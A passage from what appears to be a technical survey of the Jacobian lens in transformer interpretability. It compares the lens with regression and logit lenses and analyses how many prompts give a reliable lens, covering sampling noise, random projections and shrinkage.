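The uniform distribution violates an assumption of the derivation because its density drops abruptly to zero at the edges. The gap formula above omits the edge terms, which here make up the entire average derivative, (f(√3) − f(−√3))/(2√3) = 3.

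In the two-value case, h³ equals h at both points, so a line with slope 1 predicts every output perfectly. Replacing h³ with f(h) = h would leave the data and the best-fit slope unchanged, but the average derivative would fall from 3 to 1. The average derivative depends on how the function behaves immediately around each activation, which no dataset of activations and outputs records.

*How to track your tangent space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. If the activations lie on a smooth surface with fewer than d dimensions, there are other smooth functions that give the same output for every activation on the surface but have a different average Jacobian. The difference between the average Jacobians can be any matrix that gives zero for every direction tangent to the surface at all of its points. A regression fitted to activations and outputs cannot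 distinguish these functions.

Training and limited capacity constrain a network's derivatives off the surface. In three open models, Mackey and colleagues found that much of the Jacobian lens's useful signal came from these derivatives. The derivatives along the surface partly cancelled when averaged, especially in middle and late layers. The exact split is uncertain because the measurements rely on an approximation of the surface.

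### Associations that only a regression includes

Nanda argues that a regression includes whatever usually accompanies a concept, and that a Jacobian leaves these associations out because an infinitesimal nudge is too small to make later layers compute them. The shape of the distribution matters here too, because Stein's lemma would rule out any such difference if the activations were Gaussian and y depended only on h.

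The argument does work for a concept that is usually absent (h = 0) and occasionally fully present (h = 1). Suppose later layers add an associated concept only when h is above about 0.5. Let f(h) = h + g(h), where g climbs smoothly from 0 to 1 between h = 0.4 and h = 0.6 and is flat elsewhere. The derivative is 1 at both h = 0 and h = 1, so the average derivative is 1. The best-fit slope is f(1) − f(0) = 2, because it includes the increase from the associated concept.

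The two slopes can differ even when everything is Gaussian and linear, because a transformer's final state also depends on activations at other token positions. Suppose y = h + c, where c comes from another position, h and c both have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute a network's derivatives, holds c fixed and gives a slope of 1. A regression of y on h alone gives 1.5, because c tends to rise with h. Stein's lemma still applies to the average of y at each value of h, but that average also has a slope of 1.5, which a Jacobian lens does not measure. Since tokens in the same text are correlated, such cases must be common.

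### How far activations are from Gaussian

Ostrow and colleagues object to the regression account because transformer activations are non-Gaussian. Some coordinates have heavy tails, and a few activations are orders of magnitude larger than the rest.

The objection shows that the proof doesn't apply to real models, but not how large the gap is. A heavy-tailed coordinate contributes nothing to the gap if the later layers are linear in it. Yan and colleagues estimated the gap at each layer of Qwen3-8B and found that it shrank towards the output, as did the error of the best affine map. They suggest that these two errors explain why the Jacobian lens fails in early layers. Their overall score adds the two squared errors, although one is in squared units of the output and the other in squared units of output per unit of activation. The trend in each error is therefore easier to interpret than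 the total.

### Magnitude and coherence

Ostrow and colleagues offer a different account, based on a branch of dynamical systems theory that describes how small disturbances grow or shrink. Let K be the Jacobian of the final-layer state τ tokens later with respect to the current activation, in one context (a prompt and a position in it). The lens averages K over the lags τ and then over contexts. For a direction v of length 1, they define three factors:

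- Magnitude is the average length of Kv over all lags and contexts.
- Lag coherence is the average length of Kv after averaging over lags within each context, divided by the magnitude.
- Context coherence is the length of Jv, which averages over contexts too, divided by the numerator of the lag coherence.

The denominators cancel, so the product of the three factors equals the length of Jv. The table shows three directions that each affect a single output coordinate, with two contexts and two lags.

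| Effect of the direction | Context 1 | Context 2 | Magnitude | Lag coherence | Context coherence | Length of Jv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Varies with lag | 3, −2 | 3, −2 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Varies with context | 3, 3 | −2, −2 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The last two directions have 2.5 times the typical effect of the first but only half its weight in the lens. By this account, the lens should favor information like a document's topic, which influences many later tokens in a similar way, over information like word type, which changes from token to token.

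None of the factors involves the variance of the activations, so the lens can favor a direction along which activations barely vary. Consistent with this, Gurnee and colleagues found in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that sums of a few Jacobian lens vectors, used to approximate activations, never accounted for more than 10% of the activation variance at any layer. Backpropagation computes the derivative along a low-variance direction directly, without the noise that low variance causes in a least-squares map.

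### Evidence for the three factors

Ostrow and colleagues tested the account on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3-14B. For each model, they used 512 Wikipedia articles to fit a lens from the middle layer to the last, and took the 50 directions with the most weight in that lens. They then measured the three factors on 80 passages from news articles, dialogues, poems, contracts and recipes.

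All three factors fell steadily from the highest-ranked direction to the lowest in every model, and the lens directions were consistently more coherent than random ones. Directions from principal component analysis and two methods for finding slowly changing signals showed much less order. However, principal components had surprisingly large magnitudes, which in Qwen3-14B matched those of the lens directions after the fifth.

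Ranking the lens directions by the length of Jv guarantees that the product of the three factors falls with rank on the fitting text. The tests found that each factor also fell separately, and on other kinds of text, which the ranking does not guarantee. The baselines were at a disadvantage because they use only activations, not the model's derivatives. A closer comparison would rank directions by magnitude alone, using the same Jacobians, to show how much the coherence terms add. The tests covered only one layer per model and one range of lags.

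An experiment with small transformers is more direct, because the researchers controlled the factors. They trained two-layer models to predict symbols generated by three hidden variables. In one set of runs, the variables persisted for different lengths of time, which changes the magnitude. The lens ranked them in the predicted order in every run. In another set, the variables cycled through their states at different speeds, which changes the lag coherence. The lens again ranked them correctly in every run at one layer and in all but one run at the other.

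When the variables differed in context coherence, the theory again predicted their ranking correctly, but not the measured values. It gave a coherence of zero for one variable, while the value in the transformers was much higher. The theory therefore seems better at predicting which directions the lens favors than how strongly it favors them.

### Why the average may resemble no single Jacobian

The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches a set of perpendicular input directions. Ostrow and colleagues construct a case in which every Jacobian has the same steeply decaying singular values, but which direction gets which value is random in each context.

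Suppose the Jacobian has singular values 8, 4, 2 and 1 along four directions in every context, and each direction gets every value equally often across contexts. In any one context, the Jacobian stretches one direction eight times as much as another, but over many contexts all four singular values of the average approach 3.75. A researcher looking at the average would conclude that the model treats the four directions alike, although it treats them differently in every context. Adding prompts makes the average flatter, because the estimand is itself the flat matrix.

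For comparison, they computed 768 exact Jacobians for each of the four real models, using prompts that included code, mathematics and several languages. Plots of the leading singular values and their directions show that the average Jacobian differs from the individual ones in these models too.

The flattening depends on the order being unrelated across contexts. If the same directions have large effects everywhere, those effects stay large in the average, and the three factors measure how far this holds. The average summarizes a direction's typical effect across many texts reasonably well, but it is a poor guide to what the model will do on one particular prompt.

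The choice of what to average also changes the estimand. The lens for the Claude Sonnet 4.5 model used derivatives of the second-to-last layer, because including the last layer sometimes made the readouts noisier. Gurnee and colleagues also tried holding attention patterns fixed and restricting the average to the current position or to later ones, and found fairly similar performance across these designs. Nanda notes that versions restricted to one position outperformed the logit lens only mildly, and concludes that most of the measured advantage comes from including later positions. Yan and colleagues' filter also changes the estimand, because it keeps only the pairs of positions with the largest derivatives.

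### Which lens finds the concepts a model uses

The tuned lens recovered the fewest intermediate concepts in Gurnee and colleagues' test, described in the previous section. The test used six sets of prompts, covering multi-step factual questions, word associations, translation, arithmetic, rhyme and misspelled words. The intermediate concepts were known and appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

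The researchers applied each lens at one chosen position in the prompt and counted a concept as recovered if it was among the top k tokens at any layer. They combined the recovery rates for different values of k into a score, which is 1 if the lens always ranks the concept first. The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was small for factual questions and associations, and large for the other four sets.

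To test whether the model uses these directions, they removed the activation's component along each lens's vector for the intermediate concept and measured the change in the model's output by KL divergence. On the multi-step factual questions, the change was roughly twice as large for the Jacobian lens as for either of the other lenses.

The ablation result is weaker evidence than it looks. KL divergence measures any change in the output, including changes caused by damage to unrelated information. A Jacobian lens vector also has a large average effect on the output by construction, which gives it some advantage on this test.

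The swap test is stricter because the model has to give a specific new answer. The researchers measured how much of the activation lay along the vectors for two concepts, exchanged the two amounts, and left the rest of the activation unchanged. A swap succeeded if the model's top answer became the one implied by the new concept. In models of three sizes, swaps along Jacobian lens vectors succeeded substantially more often than those along the other lenses' vectors.

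*MicroLens* (2026) found that the better lens depends on the intervention. The simplest intervention adds the direction for a new answer at the last token. Adding the logit lens direction made the new answer the top prediction for at least 90% of items from layers 6–8 onwards, whereas the Jacobian lens direction reached that rate only at layers 22–30. The residual stream carries the logit lens direction almost unchanged to the end of the model, where it makes the model output the new answer. The Jacobian lens was better for swapping facts, where logit lens swaps succeeded on only 2% and 16% of items in two tests at the layers compared.

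### A regression lens that nearly matches

The tuned lens's poor results do not show that regression in general is worse, because Gurnee and colleagues also built a different regression lens that did about as well as the Jacobian lens. They call it the template lens. For each of about 12,700 words, they had Claude write passages that stop just before the word would naturally appear. They averaged the model's activations at the end of those passages to get μ_w, and calculated

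t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ_w − μ)

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance over all the passages. This is the LDA direction with a ridge penalty, from the earlier section on covariance shrinkage. They justify it using Stein's lemma: if activations were Gaussian and the probability of the next word depended on h alone, t_w with no penalty would be proportional to the average derivative of that probability.

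Neither condition holds, but the two lenses performed similarly on single-token concepts. On one set of multi-step questions, the template lens was slightly worse at recovering concepts and modestly better at swapping them. On another set, it was modestly better at recovering them and worse at swapping them. The non-Gaussian shape of the activations therefore seems to do limited harm on these tests.

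The template lens still has some of the faults of a regression. Like the tuned lens, it sometimes skipped ahead to the answer in early layers. As with probes, similar scores do not show that the two lenses have similar directions.

### When two lenses disagree

Gurnee and colleagues compared the vectors that the Jacobian, logit and tuned lenses assign to the same token. Through roughly the first third of the model, the Jacobian lens vectors were nearly perpendicular to those of the other two lenses. Their cosine similarity with the logit lens vectors rose to about 0.7 by the middle layers, and all three lenses converged near the output. Someone who saw only the early layers might suspect that the Jacobian lens was estimated from too few prompts or that the tuned lens had overfitted.

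A regression lens and a Jacobian lens could disagree this much even if both were estimated perfectly, because the two slopes can still differ with infinite data, as they do for the cubic. Their disagreement therefore does not by itself show that either is badly fitted.

Agreement between the Jacobian lens and a regression is also weak evidence that either one captures how the output depends on the input. If f(h) = h² and h is a standard Gaussian, the average derivative and the best-fit slope are both zero, although the output depends entirely on h.

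As with probes, refitting each lens on separate texts shows how much of the disagreement between the two kinds of lens is noise. Suppose that, across separate texts, two Jacobian lenses have a cosine of 0.9, two regression lenses have a cosine of 0.8, and a Jacobian lens and a regression lens have a cosine of 0.5. If the errors in the fits are independent, the estimated cosine with unlimited data is 0.5 / √(0.9 × 0.8), or about 0.59, so noise explains only a small part of the disagreement.

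## How many prompts a Jacobian lens needs

A Jacobian lens is an average over prompts, so its sampling noise shrinks predictably as prompts are added. Published lenses use from 25 to 1,000 prompts. Whether 25 is enough depends on the layer and on whether the researcher is looking for one expected word or interpreting whatever tokens rank highest.

### The fitting algorithm

A single backward pass computes the derivatives of one number with respect to everything earlier in the network. The final state has d coordinates, so each prompt takes d backward passes. Gurnee and colleagues give the procedure in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*:

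1. Run the model on a prompt and store the activations.
2. Add up coordinate i of the final state over all positions, and backpropagate from that sum. This gives a vector of d derivatives at every layer and position.
3. Average these vectors over the positions. For each layer, the result is row i of the prompt's matrix.
4. Repeat for every i from 1 to d.
5. Average the matrices over prompts.

One backward pass covers all layers, but fitting on 1,000 prompts at d = 4,096 still takes about 4.1 million passes. Software runs many of them in parallel, but the speedup is limited. For Inkling, a model with about 950 billion parameters, *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)* reports about 526 seconds per prompt on a machine with eight H200 GPUs.

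Step 2 sums the effects on the current and later positions instead of averaging them. In a 128-token prompt, there are 64.5 of these positions on average, so the entries are about 64 times larger than an average over all pairs of positions would give. If all prompts have the same length, this factor is constant and the final normalization removes it, so the readout stays the same.

Most public recipes skip the first few positions. Many attention heads attend heavily to the first token whatever it is, so the derivatives there can be unlike those elsewhere. Skipping positions changes the quantity being estimated, and the effect varies by model. Gurnee and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement from skipping on Claude Sonnet 4.5. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* found that skipping 32 positions on GPT-2 Small improved the median rank of the model's own next token in early layers from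 8,320 to 408. Using five times as many prompts changed almost nothing.

The order of averaging matters when prompts differ in length. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* skips the first four positions and the last one of each prompt, so a 128-token prompt has 123 usable positions and a 28-token prompt has 23. Averaging within each prompt first gives the two prompts equal weight, while pooling all positions would give the longer one 84%. The two methods estimate different averages, but they agree if every prompt has 128 tokens.

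Positions within a prompt are correlated, partly because their derivatives pass through many of the same later tokens. When estimating sampling noise, 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens therefore count as 1,000 independent draws, not 128,000.

### The 1/√n law

Let J⁽ᵖ⁾ be the matrix from prompt p, and write J⁽ᵖ⁾ = J + Eₚ, where the error Eₚ averages to zero over prompts. The lens fitted on n independent prompts is

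Ĵ = J + (E₁ + … + Eₙ)/n

The Frobenius norm ‖·‖ of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In the average of ‖Ĵ − J‖², the cross terms between different prompts vanish because their errors are independent, which leaves

average of ‖Ĵ − J‖² = V/n, where V = average of ‖Eₚ‖²

The root-mean-square error is therefore √(V/n), so halving it takes four times as many prompts. This error has no peak at n = d, unlike that of a least-squares probe. A lens fitted on ten prompts is noisy but unbiased, even though it has 16.8 million entries.

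V depends on how much the Jacobians differ between prompts. The previous section described context coherence, a measure from Ostrow and colleagues of how consistent a direction's effect is across contexts. Suppose a direction has an effect of the same size in every prompt, with coherence ρ between prompts. The relative error in its average effect is then

√((1/ρ² − 1)/n)

| Coherence ρ | Error, 10 prompts | Error, 100 prompts | Error, 1,000 prompts | Prompts for a 10% error |
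|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 15% | 5% | 2% | 23 |
| 0.5 | 55% | 17% | 5% | 300 |
| 0.2 | 155% | 49% | 15% | 2,400 |

The coherent directions that the lens favors are therefore also the ones it estimates well from few prompts.

### Measuring the error from two halves

Nobody knows J exactly, but a researcher can estimate the error by splitting the n prompts into two halves and fitting a lens to each. Each half has n/2 prompts, so its mean squared error is 2V/n. The errors are independent, so the mean squared difference between the two lenses is 4V/n and the root-mean-square difference is

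2√(V/n)

The difference between the lenses fitted on each half of the prompts is twice the error of the full-sample lens, which is the average of the two. This check needs no extra backward passes, because the researcher can save both halves and then merge them. The Inkling lens includes its two 125-prompt halves as separate files, so anyone can estimate its error by halving the difference between them.

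A cosine between halves can overstate their agreement. The residual stream carries every activation forward unchanged, so each J contains an identity matrix that is unrelated to what the layers compute. For the Olmo lenses, the raw cosine between a randomly initialized model's lens vectors and the trained model's was 0.509, but it fell to 0.008 after the identity's contribution was removed.

The same documentation gives a cosine of 0.987 between lenses fitted on two separate sets of 25 prompts. If each lens has a relative error r, the expected cosine is about 1/(1 + r²), so r is about 11%. By the 1/√n law, r would be about 6% with 100 prompts and 2% with 1,000. If the 0.987 includes the identity, the relative error in the part the model learned is larger.

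Some errors can be mistaken for sampling noise. An early version of the Olmo code recorded the activation entering each block instead of the one leaving it. The resulting lens had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with a published lens, which the code's developer describes as close enough to pass for noise. Fixing the error raised the similarity to 0.9984.

The change in the average as prompts are added is a poor substitute for comparing the averages from two halves of the prompts, because it can be much smaller than the error. With n prompts and per-prompt variance V, adding one prompt typically moves the average by about √V/n, which is √n times smaller than the error. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) used this measure for lenses fitted on 1,000 prompts, and found a final relative shift of at most 0.016 for Huginn, a model that applies the same layers repeatedly, and about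 0.005 for a Qwen lens. If these shifts came from adding the last single prompt, they imply relative errors of up to about 50% for Huginn and 16% for Qwen. If they came from adding the last 100 prompts, the errors are only about three times the shifts.

### How noise puts false tokens at the top

A lens gives token q the score u · Ĵh before normalization, where u is the token's row of the unembedding matrix. The error in the score is u · (Ĵ − J)h. If the errors in the matrix entries are independent with standard deviation τ, this has a standard deviation of τ‖u‖‖h‖, and ‖Ĵ − J‖ is about dτ. For a token unrelated to the activation, the true score is typically about ‖u‖‖h‖‖J‖/d. The ratio of noise to typical score is therefore

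‖Ĵ − J‖/‖J‖

which is the relative Frobenius error. With an error of 10%, each token's score has noise about a tenth the size of a typical score.

That can matter even if it seems harmless for any one token, because the readout shows only the highest of perhaps 150,000 scores. For N = 150,000, the largest of N independent Gaussian noise terms averages about 4.5 standard deviations, slightly below the 4.9 given by the approximation √(2 ln N).

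Suppose 150,000 irrelevant tokens all have the same true score, and a concept's true score is 3 noise standard deviations higher. Noise will typically put about 200 of those tokens ahead of the concept. Using four times as many prompts halves the noise, so the gap becomes 6 standard deviations and the concept will usually rank first. Adding more prompts after that would hardly change its rank, although the matrix would keep getting more accurate.

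Real token scores are correlated, so this is only a rough guide. All 150,000 errors come from the same d numbers in (Ĵ − J)h, and tokens with similar unembedding rows have similar errors. Even with only 4,096 independent errors, the largest would average about 3.6 standard deviations. Tokens with long unembedding rows also have noisier scores, so they are more likely to appear at the top by mistake.

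Averaging readouts over many activations does not remove the estimation noise in Ĵ, because every readout uses the same Ĵ. A false token can therefore recur across similar activations and look like a consistent finding. Refitting the lens on other prompts is the way to check whether a recurring token comes from this noise.

Counting words chosen in advance is much less sensitive to noise than freely reading a lens's top tokens. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) fitted a lens to Qwen3-8B on only 24 texts of 128 tokens. It then counted how many of the top ten tokens came from a fixed list of 50 English and Chinese words for falsity and confusion, and averaged the counts over each response. If noise alone ordered a 150,000-token vocabulary, any one top ten would have about a 0.3% chance of including a token from a list of 50. However, the listed words have related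 meanings, so one error could raise many of them at once. A second lens fitted on 24 other texts would be a useful check.

### What happens as the number of prompts grows

Gurnee and colleagues fitted lenses to Claude Sonnet 4.5 using 1 to 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. They scored each lens with the tests described in the previous section, which measure how well it recovers known intermediate concepts and what effect ablating its vectors has. About 10 prompts were enough to beat the logit lens and the tuned lens, and more prompts improved the scores modestly.

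Going from 10 prompts to 1,000 cuts the sampling error by a factor of ten, so the modest gains suggest that most of the tested concepts already had a signal stronger than the noise with 10 prompts. The test measures where a known word ranks, so it provides less evidence about unexpected words. A false token ranked above the right one lowers the recovery score only slightly, but it could mislead a reader who doesn't know the answer.

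Coarse patterns also appear with few prompts. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) fitted lenses to Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes images and text, using 1, 5, 10, 100 and 1,000 prompts. It compared layers by CKA, which measures whether two sets of vectors have the same pattern of similarities among themselves. A broad difference between early and late layers was visible with one prompt, and the pattern at 100 closely resembled the one at 1,000. With only one prompt, some of the similarity between neighbouring layers may come from shared noise, because these layers have most of their backward pass in common. The Inkling halves had a median CKA of 0.997 for the same layer. However, CKA ignores rotations, so it is a poor measure of the error in any particular token's vector.

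In an engineer's measurements on GPT-2 Medium, the error closely followed the 1/√n law but was about four times larger at layer 4 than at layer 20. Layer 4 therefore needs about 16 times as many prompts to be equally accurate, or about 1,000 prompts to match 60 at layer 20. Derivatives from early layers pass through more nonlinear layers, which may be why they vary more between prompts.

At 100 prompts, the measured error was below the difference between lenses fitted on disjoint halves. That difference is itself sampling noise and would also shrink with more prompts, so the engineer was wrong to take this result as confirmation that 100 prompts is the saturation point. A disjoint-half comparison shows how large the error is, but the researcher still has to decide whether that is small enough.

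In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) refitted Jacobian lenses for Ministral-3-8B on separate sets of 100 texts in the same language. At one layer, the top token changed on at most 10% of prompts. Between an English lens and a Chinese one at that layer, it differed on every prompt. Fitting on more texts would reduce the disagreement between same-language lenses, but the English and Chinese lenses disagree because they estimate different quantities. The language of a lens's tokens is therefore weak evidence about the language the model is "thinking" in.

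The Jacobian lens for images in *JLD* (October 2026) was also stable across halves of its calibration set (see the first section). A lens fitted to a single image had a median overlap of 0.72 with the lens fitted to all 100 images, while two random subspaces would overlap by 0.167. Two independent fits to the same image overlapped by only 0.69, so most of the difference between the one-image and 100-image lenses seems to come from estimation noise rather than differences between images.

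This is weaker evidence for language models than it looks, because the image lens averages JᵀJ, which measures the squared size of each direction's effect. Squared effects cannot cancel between images, but the effects averaged in an ordinary Jacobian lens can cancel between prompts. A direction with large but inconsistent effects would therefore be easy to estimate with the image lens and hard to estimate with an ordinary Jacobian lens.

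### Heavy tails, means and medians

The 1/√n law holds for any distribution with a finite V, but it describes an average over many refits. If a few prompts have enormous derivatives, most small samples will miss them, and they will dominate the few samples that include them. Gurnee and colleagues found that Jacobians are sometimes heavy-tailed enough for the choice of estimator to matter. They considered dropping positions with unusually large activations and prompts with unusually large Jacobians. They also tried replacing the mean over prompts with the median of each entry.

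Suppose a matrix entry is 1 in 99% of prompts and 101 in the rest, so its mean is 2. A sample of ten prompts has a 90% chance of missing the large value, which gives a sample mean of 1. Otherwise, the sample mean is 11 or more. The sample median is far more stable because it is almost always 1, but it underestimates the average derivative by 1 even with unlimited data.

The median has two other drawbacks. With Gaussian errors, its variance is about 1.57 times that of the mean, so it takes about 57% more prompts to reach the same precision. It also depends on the choice of coordinates, because the median of a sum is generally not the sum of the medians. This means a token's score under a median lens is generally not the median of its scores under the individual Jacobians.

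Gurnee and colleagues compared five recipes on Sonnet 4.5, with both mean and median, and got fairly consistent results. The mean, with derivatives of the second-to-last layer, was slightly better at recovering concepts. Heavy tails could still matter more with 25 prompts than with 1,000, because one extreme prompt has a weight of 4% in a mean over 25 prompts and 0.1% in a mean over 1,000.

### Random projections

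Some public lenses save time by replacing the d backward passes with a few random ones, a method called Hutchinson estimation. Each random pass backpropagates from v · h′, where h′ is the final state and v is a vector of d random signs, each +1 or −1. The pass returns vᵀJ⁽ᵖ⁾, the sum of the rows of J⁽ᵖ⁾ with random signs. Multiplying on the left by v gives vvᵀJ⁽ᵖ⁾, an unbiased estimate of J⁽ᵖ⁾ because vvᵀ averages to the identity.

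The estimate is unbiased but very noisy. For random signs, the average of (vvᵀ − I)² is (d − 1)I, so a single projection has a mean squared error of (d − 1)‖J⁽ᵖ⁾‖². With m fresh projections for each of n prompts, the total is

V/n + (d − 1)(‖J‖² + V)/(nm)

The first term is the noise from choosing prompts and the second comes from the projections.

The *jspace-lenses* collection has lenses for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, each fitted on 1,000 prompts with 32 projections. For the Llama lens, d is 4,096. If V equals ‖J‖², so that a single prompt's error is as large as the lens itself, an exact lens fitted on 1,000 prompts would have a relative error of 3%. The projections raise this to about 51%, roughly the error of an exact lens fitted on four prompts. That exact fit would take about 16,000 backward passes, half as many as the 32,000 used for the random fit. If the Jacobians vary much more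 between prompts, the random fit is as accurate as an exact fit on up to about eight prompts.

At a relative error of 51%, the largest of 150,000 noise terms is about 2.3 times a typical token score, so a token with ten times the typical score would still stand out. Scores for weaker tokens would be unreliable, as would angles between lens vectors. The calculation assumes that each prompt uses new random vectors. If a program reused the same 32 vectors for every prompt, the fitted matrix would have a rank of at most 32, and adding prompts would never remove the projection noise.

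*Randomized algorithms in numerical linear algebra for scientific computing* (2026) describes a standard way to reduce such noise when estimating a matrix's trace by splitting off a known part and applying the random vectors only to the remainder. For a Jacobian lens, the identity contributed by the residual stream is an obvious part to split off. The researcher would estimate J − I from the projections and add the exact identity back, which leaves the estimand unchanged.

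Random projections work much better for the image lens. *JLD* splits the lens's squared error in the same way, into a part that falls with the number of images and a part that falls with the total number of projections. About 40 directions dominate the lens's matrix, so the projection noise depends on that number instead of on thousands of dimensions. Cutting the projections from eight to two per image crop still gave an overlap of 0.967 with the original subspace.

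A researcher who needs only a few directions can avoid projection noise. One backward pass from v · h′ gives vᵀJ⁽ᵖ⁾ exactly, so the lens vector for one token requires one pass per prompt. The Olmo collection uses this method to follow 32 fixed directions through 24 training checkpoints without computing full matrices for each checkpoint.

### What the public lenses can support

The documentation of *jacobian-lens*, Anthropic's reference code, says that the paper used 1,000 prompts and that about 100 is "usable". *Jacobian Lens Playground* also suggests about 100 for a first lens, and says the released lenses from Neuronpedia, a site for exploring models' internals, use 1,000. Some users have treated the lower figure as a recommendation. *Silent Alarm* (2026), which compares how models recognize danger, fitted its lenses on 100 prompts and credited that number to Gurnee and colleagues.

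Other public lenses vary more widely in the number of prompts they use. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* covers eight models with 25 prompts each and describes its recipe as faithful to the paper, although the paper's default is 40 times as many prompts. *jacobian lens* uses 100 prompts, and *Qwen3-8B Jacobian Lens (jlens)* uses 1,000 after a pilot with 100. The last column of the table applies the 1/√n law for the same model and layer.

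| Lens | Prompts | Text | Noise relative to 1,000 exact prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* | 25 | The Pile | 6.3 times |
| *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* | 25 | The Pile | 6.3 times |
| *jacobian lens* | 100 | WikiText | 3.2 times |
| *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)* | 250 | WikiText | 2 times |
| *Qwen3-8B Jacobian Lens (jlens)* | 1,000 | FineWeb | 1 |
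| *jspace-lenses* | 1,000, with 32 projections | Mixed | About 11 to 16 times, if V is at least ‖J‖² |

A lens fitted on 25 prompts is enough to check whether a strong, expected concept appears in the middle or late layers. It can also be used to compare two versions of a model if both lenses are fitted on the same prompts, because much of the noise is shared and cancels in the difference. The Olmo documentation treats drift between checkpoints as uninterpretable if it is smaller than the difference between lenses fitted on separate sets of prompts, which have a cosine of 0.987. That limit may be too strict for lenses fitted on identical prompts, although the result would then apply only to those 25 documents. A single surprising token from a 25-prompt lens should not be interpreted until the lens has been refitted.

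With 100 prompts, a lens is fairly reliable for broad comparisons between layers and for averages over many readouts of words chosen in advance. Individual top tokens are usually stable, but the Ministral refits suggest that up to a tenth may change at some layers. *Silent Alarm* bases its measurements on the top 100 tokens. The lower entries in that list are less reliable because noise of about 3.2 standard deviations is enough to put an irrelevant token into the top 100, while reaching first place takes about 4.5.

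Claims about small differences in angle, weakly ranked tokens or early layers need closer to 1,000 exact prompts, and a comparison at the relevant layer between lenses fitted on each half of the prompts. On GPT-2 Medium, layer 4 was so noisy that even 1,000 prompts would not guarantee a precise lens there.

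## Shrinking, filtering and truncating a fitted Jacobian lens

A Jacobian lens can give poor readouts even when fitted on plenty of prompts, and researchers have proposed several changes to the matrix or to how they average it. Some of these changes reduce sampling noise. Most also replace the average derivative with a different quantity, so a higher score doesn't mean the new matrix is a better estimate of J.

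### Adding a multiple of the identity

The engineer who measured the 1/√n law on GPT-2 Medium also found that the Jacobian lens agreed less with the model's next token than the logit lens did. A few directions in the matrix had about ten times the gain of the residual stream's pass-through, and they pushed predictions toward grammatical words and punctuation. The engineer replaced J with J + λI, and agreement rose with λ at every layer. At layer 12 it reached 0.294, compared with 0.275 for the logit lens.

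The new matrix sends an activation h to Jh + λh. Because the final normalization removes scale, the readout is the same as for

(1 − α)Jh + αh, where α = λ/(1 + λ)

At α = 0 this is the Jacobian lens, and as α approaches 1 it becomes the logit lens. The method is therefore shrinkage towards the identity, like weight decay in a tuned lens. If the logit lens agrees with the next token better than the Jacobian lens does at some layer, agreement must rise somewhere along the path, regardless of any errors in J. The only new information is the amount by which agreement at an intermediate α exceeds agreement at both ends, which is 0.019 at layer 12.

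That excess is weak evidence because the best point on a path can't score below either end on the data used to choose it. The chosen λ needs to be evaluated on a separate test set. Some of the engineer's quality measurements also used only 32 samples. An agreement rate of 0.28 on 32 independent cases would have a standard error of about 0.08, although scoring several positions per text and comparing lenses on the same texts would reduce the uncertainty. The result also comes from one small model.

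Even a real excess wouldn't show that J was noisy, because averaging two lenses can also help when they make different mistakes. Suppose neither lens has any sampling error. The Jacobian lens gives the right token a score of 2 and two wrong tokens 3 and 0, while the logit lens gives the same three tokens 2, 0 and 3. Each lens ranks a wrong token first, but their average scores are 2, 1.5 and 1.5, which puts the right token first.

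Shrinkage also reduces noise. At α = 0.5, the rescaled matrix has a quarter of the sampling variance of J. But a fixed λ leaves a bias that more prompts don't remove, and the engineer thought the problem was that the matrix weighted directions badly, not that it was imprecise. If the engineer is right, adding λI changes the estimand to something between the average derivative and the logit lens.

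### A failed replication on GPT-2

An independent replication found the same weakness on GPT-2 Small. It measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token on 60 held-out prompts at each of 11 layers. The Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11. The token's median rank under the Jacobian lens was in the thousands at early layers and between about 5 and 38 in the last two, while under the logit lens it stayed between 1 and 43 throughout. On GPT-2 Medium, the Jacobian lens did worse at 22 of 23 layers and tied at the other.

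A coding error is an unlikely explanation. With J set to the identity, the code reproduced the logit lens exactly, and its derivatives matched estimates from small changes to the activations, with a relative error below one in a million.

Sampling noise doesn't explain the result either. As the previous section noted, fitting on five times as many prompts changed almost nothing, though it should have more than halved the noise. Skipping the first 32 positions improved the early-layer ranks about twentyfold, but the Jacobian lens still lost at every layer. This suggests that the choice of positions to average over, which is part of the estimand, mattered much more than the number of prompts.

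The replication also tested predictions of tokens further ahead, which should suit a lens that averages over later positions. At layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, the Jacobian lens gave the tokens up to five positions ahead a log-probability 8 to 9 nats lower than the logit lens did, a factor of several thousand in probability. The gap hardly changed with distance. A readout that is confident about the wrong tokens everywhere would produce such a gap, so it may reflect poor calibration more than a poor ability to predict later tokens. On GPT-2 Medium, the gap grew from 5.0 nats one token ahead to 7.3 nats five tokens ahead.

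The logit lens is hard to beat on GPT-2. Belrose and colleagues found that it works reasonably well there but fails on the BLOOM and OPT models. The tutorial *The Jacobian lens*, which uses the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, describes the logit lens's middle-layer readouts as noise.

### Next-token agreement as a test

Gurnee and colleagues think that agreement with the model's output is the wrong test for a lens. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, they argue that training a lens to match the final output finds correlations instead of causal effects. Their Jacobian lens for Claude mostly agreed with the output less than the logit lens did, but it recovered more intermediate concepts. The GPT-2 replication also found lower agreement but didn't test whether the Jacobian lens recovered more intermediate concepts.

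The two measures can differ widely, as they did for a lens fitted to Qwen3-8B on 100 prompts. Its top token matched the model's at only 1.4% of positions at layer 9 and 1.1% at layer 18. But on a prompt about the currency of the country shaped like a boot, the lens listed "Italy" and "Italian" between layers 18 and 26, and "Euro" at layer 27. An agreement score would count "Italy" and "Italian" as errors.

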